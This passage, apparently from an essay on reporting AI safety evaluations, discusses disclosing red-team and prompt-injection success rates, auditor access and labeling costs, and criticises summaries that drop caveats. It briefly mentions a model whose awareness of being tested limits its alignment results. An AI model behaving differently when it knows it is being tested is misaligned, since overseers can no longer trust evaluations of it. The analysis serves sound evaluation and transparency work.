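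Most items on the list carry no such risk. Knowing that a rate is per conversation, that the judge has a 5% error rate or that the testers made 15 attempts doesn't help anyone write a jailbreak. A developer can publish these facts, keep the prompts and thresholds private, and give the full records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If the records list every attempt, label and flag in sequence, the auditor could recalculate the rates in other units and under stricter matching rules. There is some precedent for this kind of access. OpenAI shared sensitive threat scenarios with selected outside experts, and let private red teams see which stage of its safeguards had blocked an attack.

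An audit can't fully replace publication. Other researchers can't check a result if all they see is the auditor's approval, and the auditor may depend on the developer for future work. If a developer withholds a figure, it should at least say which one and why, so that readers don't mistake a withheld result for a test that nobody ran.

Cost is a weaker objection for most items, since the evaluator already knows the unit, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. The expensive items are the judge's error rates and the labels for harmless traffic. At the price Souly and colleagues paid per response, labeling the 10,000 outputs in the invented example once would cost about $18,000, and experts in biology or cybersecurity would charge far more. By comparison, even at an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, the measured portion of Astra's automated red-teaming would cost $200,000.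 A large developer can afford the labels, and a small research group that can't could label a random sample and report the wider interval.

The last objection is that readers will lose the main result in the detail. The Astra card has dozens of tables and charts, and OpenAI published a one-page summary on the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points, including that Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol, but gives no attack success rate. It also repeats the coding simulation result without the caveat, given in the summary at the top of the full card, that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results show.

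A short summary is useful, and a few extra words are enough to include the unit and the most important condition. For prompt injection, OpenAI could have written, "With safeguards on, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%." For the invented classifier, the summary would be that it caught 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless ones.
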